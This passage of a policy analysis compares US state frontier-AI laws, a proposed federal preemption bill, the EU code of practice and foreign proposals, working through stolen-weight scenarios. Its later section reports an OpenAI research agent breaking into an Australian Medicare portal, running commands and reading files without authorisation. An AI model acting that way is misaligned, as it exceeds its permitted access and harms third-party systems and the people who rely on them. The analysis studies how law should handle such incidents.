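| Outside checks | Twice a year | Yearly audit; very large developers also need an IVO | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |

### How each version would affect Illinois's audit

Suppose Congress passes one of the two later versions and the president signs it on 1 July 2027, six months before Illinois's annual audit duty begins.

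On the sponsors' reading, the July bill's ceiling would prevent Illinois from ever enforcing that duty. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to hire an auditor under federal law, so the first audits could start six months later than Illinois planned. The federal audits would also cover less, because the auditor would check only the framework, while the Illinois audit also covers other duties such as transparency reports. The software company from the earlier example would not need any audit.

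In exchange, the Illinois attorney general could opt in to receive redacted audit reports and seek daily penalties and injunctions. The largest developers would also face an IVO that can criticise the framework itself. The federal checks would probably be stricter than the Illinois audit for a company such as OpenAI, but they might be weaker or absent for a smaller developer.

Under the floor, Illinois could keep its audit if the audit is "more protective". The answer depends on what a court or agency compares:

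- If it compares one audit with the other, Illinois's covers more duties and should stand.
- If it compares the two laws as wholes, the federal one has minimum framework standards, IVOs and emergency orders, so Illinois's law might fall.
- If it compares them company by company, Illinois might be able to audit the software company but not OpenAI.

Comparing individual provisions seems the most workable approach. Comparing whole laws would force someone to decide whether a broader audit is worth more than a faster incident report. A state could also lose a strict rule because another part of its law was weak. The company-by-company method would preserve the most protection, but each developer would need to work out which state and federal duties applied to it.

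Even if Illinois's audit requirement survived, the state law's equivalence clause could let a developer use the federal audit to satisfy it, provided that the new federal law met the clause's conditions.

### Who would decide that a state law is more protective

The outline, as press accounts describe it, leaves this question open. If Congress names nobody to decide it, judges will do so after a developer or the Justice Department sues. They could examine evidence from both sides, but a final answer might take years, and different courts might disagree in the meantime. Most developers would probably comply with the state law while they waited, to avoid penalties.

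Congress could instead give the decision to the Department of Commerce, which would be faster. But the department answers to the president, and this administration called HB 286 unfixable and set up a task force to challenge state laws. A later president could also reverse the department's decisions. Letting each state certify its own law would be too lenient, since a legislature is unlikely to find that its own law offers too little protection.

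A better rule would reduce the need for judgement. Congress could provide that a shorter reporting deadline, a wider definition of an incident or an additional audit always counts as more protective, and leave only disputed cases to the courts. Some state requirements would still be hard to classify, such as one that developers publish details of their security measures, which would inform the public but might also help thieves. The existing equivalence clauses avoid part of this difficulty because the state decides whether a federal rule is good enough to replace its own.

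### The case for one national rule

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said at a debate in December, according to Keith. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. He warned that varying definitions would cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state.

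These problems are real, but the frontier laws are poor examples of them. The three states use the same definitions, and no developer has to break one law to obey another. Small businesses rarely train models with 10^26 operations, and those that do have only light duties. The remaining cost is duplicate registration and reporting, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. That cost would grow if ten more states each added their own auditor rules.

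There are better reasons to want a federal law. A model that escapes its developer's control in San Francisco can cause harm anywhere, and the federal government can act across the whole country. It can also restrict a dangerous model with one order instead of waiting for several states to sue. Even Fiefia accepts some of this, and would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His own bill dealt largely with catastrophic risk, so he presumably sees state action as a stopgap until Congress acts. But none of these reasons requires a ceiling on state rules, since the federal government could issue emergency orders whether or not Illinois also required an audit.

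Large developers have an interest in the choice. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The bill would require safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports, and would override some state laws on the same three subjects as section 9(b). A company proposing such a bill would accept considerable regulation but would prefer that it come from one government.

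In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed about $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of US output, so $561 billion in revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output, or about 1 per cent of the economy every year for ten years. For those assumptions to be right, state laws would have to be holding back AI adoption on a very large scale.

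That claim is almost irrelevant to frontier laws, whatever its merits for state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but SB 53 was the only state frontier law when CCIA published the estimate. SB 53 regulates the companies that build frontier models and places no duty on hospitals or banks that use them. The FRONTIER Act would replace state paperwork with federal paperwork and add new checks, so it could not save the full cost of the state rules. Congress should give the estimate no weight when deciding whether to override the three frontier laws.

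### The case for letting states differ

The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for Fiefia's view of the states as "laboratories of democracy". Its framework rules resemble California's, its registration system and ownership disclosures follow New York's, and its yearly audit comes from Illinois. If Congress had adopted SB 53 as a ceiling in 2025, Illinois could not have enacted the audit that Obernolte and Trahan later borrowed.

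Illinois has shown that a legislature can pass an audit requirement, but nobody will know how well the audits work until after 2028. Congress has therefore copied from state laws before their results are known. This is a reason to leave room for amendment, and a federal floor would do so better than a ceiling.

Alan Butler, EPIC's president, proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections nationally. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules of preemption. Developers would have something close to a single standard on the day the law passed, but less certainty afterwards, because any state could add to it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the states' freedom to add rules essential. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), he said the June draft would turn the current floor into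 a ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake".

SB 53 would be too weak as a national standard if states could not pass stricter laws. It requires no audits, sets no minimum level of safety and may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has proposed it as a national standard, won a seat in Congress in November, and his federal agenda now includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

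SB 53 would be much easier to defend as a national minimum that states could add to. It would give people in the other 47 states published frameworks that an official could enforce on their behalf, and New York and Illinois could keep their additions. Its weaknesses would become national limits only if Congress also stopped states from correcting them.

**Whether three years is too long.** "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. SB 53's history supports him. The law had been in force for about seven months when the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in its definition of an incident. If a three-year freeze had begun in June 2026, California might have been unable to close that gap until mid-2029. The federal sponsors also took only seven weeks to cut their proposed reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

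States can be slow too. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the amended law does not take effect until January 2027. A federal agency that reviews its rules every year, as the FRONTIER Act requires for framework standards, might respond sooner than a legislature. So the length of a freeze matters less if the federal rules can change during it. Fiefia's objection is also stronger against the July bill than against the draft he seems to have had in mind. Keith attributes the three-year limit to the "Frontier AI Act", but only the June draft had one. Under section 9(b) of the July bill, states would have to wait until Congress repealed the ban.

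### The bill's prospects after the November elections

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

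Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This strengthens Trahan, who may go ahead with her floor without Obernolte. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so she would need at least four Republicans there. She would also need either the signature of a president who, according to AP, has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

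The floor makes a deal harder in one respect, because it offers industry and the White House much less of the preemption they mainly want from a federal law. A ceiling would give them preemption in exchange for audits and emergency orders, whereas under a floor companies would accept the federal duties and still face New York's and Illinois's. One possible compromise is a ceiling on matters where little is lost by having uniform rules, such as registration and report forms, and a floor on audits and the definition of an incident.

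Voters' views are of limited use in predicting the result. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined AI safety with local disputes over electricity and land. The evidence on campaign spending is even weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose preemption, and five months later she proposed a floor. She had heard the same objection from unions, state legislators and fellow Democrats, so the advertisements may have made no difference.

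States may put more pressure on Congress before it agrees on a federal law. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia intends to reintroduce HB 286 in a Republican-controlled state. Nat Purser of AVERI believes that the growing number of state laws has already made a federal law more likely. Each new state law gives developers another reason to seek a national rule, but it also gives another state a reason to oppose one that bars stricter state requirements.

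## The European Union's code of practice compared with the state laws

Companies that sell frontier models in Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act, whatever Congress decides about the state laws. The Act has imposed duties on them since August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. The EU and the three states require similar documents, but neither side accepts compliance with the other's rules in place of its own.

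### How the Act, the code and the Commission's powers fit together

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group, though a developer can argue that its model does not. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by simulating attacks on it;
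- assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stem from the most advanced capabilities;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

The EU code of practice specifies what makes an evaluation good enough and how many days amount to undue delay, which the Act does not. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, according to METR.

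A company that signs the code must still meet its duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says it is a guide to demonstrating compliance, but that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In theory, a company could keep every commitment and still break the Act. The Commission would find it hard to argue that a company had done so, because it formally judged the code adequate in August 2025. A dispute is more likely to be about whether the company kept its commitments.

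The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also lets the Commission impose fines itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice, whereas California's Attorney General has to go to court to obtain a penalty. The experts who led the code's drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough staff for this work. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

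A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties under the Act but no agreed way to show that it meets them. Article 55 requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether those means are good enough. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information than a signatory.

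A company in this position could offer the framework it publishes for California as part of its evidence. The Commission would not have to accept the framework, and would probably find that it left out some risks the EU covers. Still, this is the closest the current rules come to European recognition of a state framework, and it would work for only one company at a time.

### Stolen weights that have hurt nobody

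Larch is an invented company with $20 billion in annual revenue. It trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, sells it in the EU and all three states, and has signed the code. On 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Larch cannot get the copy back, and whoever has it can run the model without Larch's safeguards. So far, the theft has hurt nobody.

Under the three state frontier laws, Larch does not have to tell anyone about the theft. California's law counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and New York and Illinois copied that condition.

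The states' 24-hour emergency rule does not close this gap, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet injured anyone is not a critical safety incident. Even if Larch learned that the thieves planned to attack a railway station the next morning, these laws, as worded, would not require it to call the police. Larch would presumably call them anyway, but the rule does not seem to cover the kind of emergency it was meant for.

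In the EU, Larch must send the AI Office an initial report by 6 March. The code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes the "exfiltration" of model weights. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself or by any unauthorised person. Larch must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of doing so.

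The answer is less certain for a company that has not signed. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, including death and serious harm to health or property. A non-signatory could argue that a theft of model weights with no victims has caused none of these. The Commission could reply that losing control of weights worth billions is serious harm to property.

Larch could try the same argument, because the code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. But Larch's case would be weaker because it made a commitment that names the theft of weights. The code also requires its commitments to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

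The EU's rule is better suited to stolen weights than the states' rule. A warning is most useful before anyone has misused the model. By the time someone is hurt, the thieves may have made many copies. The code also supports acting early because companies may lose or overwrite the records that explain an incident. New York's original bill took a similar approach, before the state adopted California's narrower definition.

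The main argument for the states' rule is that it keeps reports few and serious. That is a good reason to exclude minor security lapses, but reports of stolen frontier model weights are unlikely to overwhelm an emergency agency.

Larch could voluntarily send California a copy of its EU report. However, SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the public records law, and that exemption might not cover a report on a theft that does not qualify as one. Unless another exemption clearly applied, Larch's lawyers would have reason to advise against sending it.

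If Larch did not report the theft, a member of its safety staff could still go to the Attorney General. California's whistleblower protection covers staff who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company had to report the theft. METR notes that employees can also contact the AI Office through an online whistleblower tool.

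### The same theft after an injury

On 20 March, someone uses the stolen model to help make a toxic gas, which seriously injures a bystander. Larch learns of the connection on 22 March. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states.

| Jurisdiction | Theft discovered on 1 March, nobody hurt | Injury linked to the theft on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
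| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services by 6 April |
| New York | No report | DIGIT by 25 March |
| Illinois | No report | Emergency agency and Attorney General by 25 March |
| EU | AI Office by 6 March | AI Office by 6 April, or by 1 April if the bystander had died |

If the attackers might strike again, Larch must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours under each state law.

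California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, which must mean when Larch learns that the theft has led to an injury. If the period started when Larch discovered the theft, the report would have been due on 16 March, before anyone was hurt.

Only the EU receives a report of the harmless theft, but New York and Illinois receive a report of the injury before the EU does. Those two states apply their 72-hour deadline to every non-emergency critical safety incident. The code sets its deadlines by the type of harm, allowing 15 days for serious harm to health, ten for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the attackers had used the model to wreck a power station's control system, the EU would have had the earliest ordinary deadline.

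The threshold for injury differs too. If the gas had caused only a mild skin burn, the three states would still require reports, because their laws refer to "bodily injury". The EU's deadline covers only serious harm to health, although Larch would have to mention the burn in its next update on the theft.

Larch could use one report for all four jurisdictions. The code's initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The states also ask why the incident meets their definition, and California's and New York's forms must record whether it involved internal use of the model. Larch could add this information on a cover page and send everything by 25 March.

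Some published comparisons give the wrong EU deadlines for a case like this. The law firm Freshfields and Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, compare California's rule with the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Frontier models instead come under Article 55 and the code.

### Which documents and tests could serve both

| Point | EU Act and code | California | Could one document or test serve both? |
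|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations | Larch's model is covered by both |
| Main risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Weapons, loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes | One assessment could, if it covers both lists |
| Framework | Full version sent to the AI Office | Published, with redactions | Yes, in two versions |
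| Report on a new model | Detailed, sent to the AI Office | Short, published | No, but the same evidence could support both |
| Assessment before release | Must find the risks acceptable | Follows the company's own framework | A test that meets the EU's standard could |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used any | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Both can penalise the same failure |

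**Models covered.** If Larch had trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's rules would have applied but California's would not. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the code's safety chapter. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find a better test. The Commission can change the EU threshold itself, while California needs a new statute to change its own. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would be the simplest way to align the two, but the EU would then have to designate any smaller model that proved dangerous.

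**Risks.** Larch could test once whether its model helps with biological weapons and use the results in both the EU and California. It would need a separate assessment of manipulation for the EU, because California's act does not cover it. The code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that range from threats to democratic processes to environmental damage. Only California's list names extortion and theft committed by a model acting alone, so an assessment written only for the EU could overlook them.

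The EU also has no equivalent of California's 50-casualty threshold, so Larch could not dismiss a risk in Europe merely because it expected 40 casualties.

**Frameworks.** The code requires Larch to give the AI Office access to the complete framework within five business days of approving it. Larch has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires Larch to publish the framework but not to submit a copy. The simplest solution is to write one framework, send the full text to the AI Office and publish a redacted version for California. When the framework changes, the changelog required by the code could also serve as the justification that California requires within 30 days.

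Some of the EU material would be awkward to publish. For example, a signatory must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far, and publishing that estimate could reveal its product plans. California would, however, let Larch redact trade secrets.

A shared document also carries a legal risk. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so the state's Attorney General might be able to enforce any extra promise about catastrophic risk that Larch makes for the EU. A cautious company might therefore write two frameworks, even though one would satisfy both sets of rules.

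The code requires Larch to defend its models against an attack by about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a criminal gang of that size stole the weights, Larch would have to explain how its security met the code's minimum. California sets no minimum, so its Attorney General would have to find a promise in Larch's framework that the company had broken.

The EU's report on a new model is much longer than California's transparency report. In it, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state what could undermine that conclusion and include at least five random samples of the model's responses from each relevant test. Publishing all this could help attackers. Larch would do better to write the EU report first and draw California's public summaries from it.

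The code lets Larch submit an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers Larch to be acting in good faith. California allows no such delay. The code also requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, while California requires no periodic updates.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under California's act, but the code requires it to justify those criteria to a regulator, and California has no official with that role.

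California's act prescribes no particular test, so an evaluation that meets the EU's standard would normally satisfy it too. The reverse is less likely, because the code calls for tests that are reproducible and that predict how the model will behave outside the laboratory. A quick internal check might meet a loosely written framework in California without meeting those conditions.

**Outside evaluation.** The code requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluation, as CSIS points out. METR reports that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model. Larch could send the evaluators' report to the AI Office and summarise their involvement in its California transparency report.

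The compliance audit that Illinois requires could also save Larch some work in Europe. The code requires each signatory to review its framework at least every 12 months, checking both whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate. An Illinois auditor's findings would help Larch check whether it followed the framework, but not whether the framework is still adequate.

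**Penalties.** Fine gives the Act's usual maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, and the Act sets the same limits for developers of general-purpose models. For Larch, 3 per cent is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Paying a fine in one jurisdiction would not protect it in the other. The EU's rules are therefore likely to determine how a large company designs its tests, even where California's are easier to enforce.

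Freshfields concludes that companies already complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models will be well placed to comply with SB 53. This is true of testing and most of the documentation, but less true of publication, because a company could satisfy the code with a short summary and have little on its website that California would accept. Complying with SB 53 meets only part of the EU's requirements. A state would therefore give up less by accepting the EU's assessments than the EU would by accepting the state's.

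### OpenAI's proposal that California accept the code

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom to propose "harmonized regulation". Under this proposal, California would treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if the company had signed the EU code or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had signed the code and had a federal testing agreement, so it would have qualified both ways.

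California did not adopt OpenAI's proposal. SB 53 does not mention the code, and its equivalence clause accepts only federal rules. Illinois's proposed Artificial Intelligence Safety Act comes closer to the proposal because it would accept the EU's safety requirements for one central duty.

The proposal's aim was reasonable, because the EU's rules are stricter on testing and California would have gained little by asking for the tests again. But OpenAI's version would have treated signing the code as proof of compliance, which the code itself does not do. A company could have signed, neglected its commitments and answered only to the Commission. Californians could also have lost access to the published frameworks, because the code requires companies to publish at most a summary, and sometimes nothing.

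California could get most of the benefit by accepting EU rules one duty at a time. Incident reporting is the best place to start. The EU allows 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, and California could reasonably treat these deadlines as equivalent to its own 15 days. It would have to keep its own rule for less serious injuries, its 24-hour emergency rule and its rule on models that deceive their developers. The EU deadlines would be much too long for New York and Illinois, which require reports within 72 hours.

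California should also require a copy of each EU report, as New York does for federal ones. Larch would then have to tell California about the stolen weights by 6 March, when nobody had yet been hurt. California would therefore learn more by accepting the EU's rule than it does under its own. The legislature would need to extend the public records exemption to these copies, and should accept only a dated version of the code.

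### What the AI Act allows the EU to accept

The Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice, including for frontier models. A revised code could, for example, include an audit requirement like Illinois's. The provision does not let a company follow another government's rules instead of the EU's. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the code about every two years, which would put the first review in 2027.

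Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could have a stronger effect. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, and the Act expressly extends this presumption to general-purpose models. Until a suitable standard exists, companies can rely on the code. If Europe based its standard on an international one, Larch could use the same method everywhere. Describing that method would also help Larch address standards in its California framework.

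The Act's provision on foreign assessment bodies is less useful. It lets the EU authorise a body from another country to check high-risk AI systems under the Act if the EU has an agreement with that country. Frontier developers, however, assess their own models under the AI Office's supervision, so there is no certificate for a foreign body to issue. An auditor approved by Illinois or California could not use this provision to approve Larch's model for Europe.

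CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the code might show which norms will shape global expectations. The code can have that influence even if no other government recognises it in law, because a company may use the code's testing methods worldwide to avoid the cost of running two sets of tests.

### Why a state cannot easily make an agreement with the EU

Mutual recognition would require an agreement, but the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Courts have read the consent rule narrowly. In 2020, a federal judge upheld California's arrangement with Quebec to link their carbon markets, rejecting the first Trump administration's argument that it was unconstitutional. A modest arrangement on AI reports might survive for similar reasons, but California would have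 to expect a lawsuit.

The EU would also have difficulty making a binding agreement with California, because its treaties provide for agreements with other countries and international organisations, and California is neither. The Commission would normally negotiate with the federal government, which has no frontier AI law to offer in exchange. California and EU officials could still sign a non-binding memorandum on sharing methods or designing similar forms.

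California can accept EU reports without an agreement with the EU, since it would only be changing its own statute. The federal government might argue that even this interferes with foreign policy, but that argument looks weak as long as the state makes no promise to the EU and lets companies choose whether to submit EU reports.

### Trade pressure and the simplification law

Trade politics make a federal agreement less likely for now. In August 2025, the US and the EU jointly promised to address unjustified digital trade barriers. Days later, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. The dispute is mostly about taxes, online platforms and competition, but it affects AI too. If the Commission accepted American safety documents, it could appear to be giving in to threats. The White House objects to European digital rules, so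 it is unlikely to welcome a state adopting them.

When Freshfields compared the two regimes, the EU was discussing a pause for parts of the AI Act. Its simplification law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the Commission's enforcement of the rules for frontier models. The law did not bring the EU's demands on frontier developers down to California's level.

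National security controls could create a more serious conflict. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive barring people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If a similar order covered Larch's model, Larch might not be able to let European officials or evaluators test it. The code allows redactions that national security law requires, so Larch could still send the AI Office a shortened report, but the office could not independently check the results.

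## How other national governments could reuse the state laws

A foreign legislature can copy SB 53 without California's permission, and the copy would apply to many of the same companies. There is little evidence so far that national governments have done this. South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Japan have laws or proposals that share features with California's act, but most appear to have other origins, judging by their dates or stated sources.

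| Country | Law or proposal | Threshold for advanced models | Connection with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations, plus other conditions | Resemblance; the act is older |
| Australia | Mandatory AI standards, with a bill planned for early 2027 | Undecided | Researchers have discussed SB 53; ministers cite other models |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law; a parliamentary committee wants a bill | None | Resemblance on a few points |
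| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | None | None; the act is older |

### South Korea's threshold and its rule for foreign companies

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, nine months before California enacted SB 53. The act covers much more than frontier models, including AI used in hiring and lending.

The decree under South Korea's AI act applies special safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, if they also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, whereas California requires developers to publish their frameworks. The Korean act has no equivalent of California's 15-day deadline for reporting individual incidents.

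The shared figure of 10^26 is weak evidence that Korea borrowed from California. The ministry included it in a draft decree in September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Korean officials could have read the California bill while it was pending, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same number.

The act also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, including 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a daily average of one million Korean users. The representative submits the company's safety results and deals with the ministry.

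SB 53 does not require developers to appoint a local representative, and California has little need for such a rule because so many frontier developers have their headquarters there. Other countries would find it useful. But Korea's maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is too small to influence a large developer, so the rule works only if companies want good relations with the Korean government.

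### Where Australia's proposals came from

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 15 July 2026 that Australia would move from voluntary guidance to mandatory AI standards, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future*. A new Office of AI in his department will draft the standards, and the government plans to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

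By 18 September, the proposals included a duty to report "rogue AI" incidents. cmwlsn (2026) welcomed this as a pleasant surprise in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*. The prime minister's office learned only the next day that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website, so the breach did not prompt the proposal, though it made a reporting duty more urgent.

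On 10 November, ministers announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists. Companies would have to:

- secure their models during development and deployment;
- manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly";
- publish safety and security frameworks;
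- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The announcement gives no start date and describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. The government could still choose a compute threshold, a revenue test or a measure of what models can do.

Published frameworks and incident reports are also central to SB 53, but Piper Alderman matches each of the six duties to a recommendation in an October letter from an Australian parliamentary committee. According to the Russian-language report *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, gave other precedents in a speech that month, comparing the government's approach with the regulation of workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banks and aviation.

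Under Charlton's approach, each company would identify and test its own risks, as in California. But its process would have to meet a government standard, which SB 53 does not require.

The clearest Australian interest in SB 53 comes from researchers. Shen and Lim argue in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, that the act has set an important precedent whether or not other governments use it as a blueprint. They say it sets a maximum fine of $10 million and lets California's Attorney General redefine "large developer". California dropped both provisions before enacting the law, so a drafter who relied on the explainer would copy rules that SB 53 does not contain.

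### Would California's incident duty have covered the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

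Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from documents released to parliament. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June rather than 19 June, probably because of the time difference with California.

| Date in 2026 | Event or hypothetical deadline |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
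| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 15 August | A 72-hour report would have been due, if the law covered the breach |
| 27 August | A 15-day report would have been due, if the law covered the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

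An exact copy of SB 53's incident-reporting duty would almost certainly not have required a report of the breach, which injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage. Much the same reasoning applies to the attack on Hugging Face.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. The agent bypassed the security of an Australian government server, but accounts of the breach do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. Even if it had deceived OpenAI, a company could reasonably deny that opening files on a statistics website showed a greater catastrophic risk.

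New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but their rules use the same categories of incident, so they would not have covered the breach either.

If the law had covered the breach, California's deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 days and a 72-hour deadline by 26. California's reporting period starts at discovery, and up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. Neither deadline would have shortened that delay. Australia could reduce such delays by requiring developers to check the records of their agents' activity regularly.

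Some of the delay happened inside the Australian government. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff saw the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Copying California's requirement to report to a named agency would have helped, provided the agency had staff on duty and instructions to tell other departments.

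### What the inquiry heard and proposed

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a joint Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited to report the breach because it wanted more facts, but had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

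OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since each wants to be the main customer of a large planned data centre that still needs Australian approval (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Still, Kwon plausibly explained that OpenAI wanted a rule because it had been trying to invent its own standard for notifying governments, and a law could supply one.

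The committee went further than incident reports in its early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and independent audits. Outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Parliament would need to legislate to make any of this binding.

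A separate government review recommended considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The Medicare breach fits the description of misaligned behaviour, which means actions that the system's developers or users did not intend, even though nobody was hurt. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, although several commit it only to exploring options.

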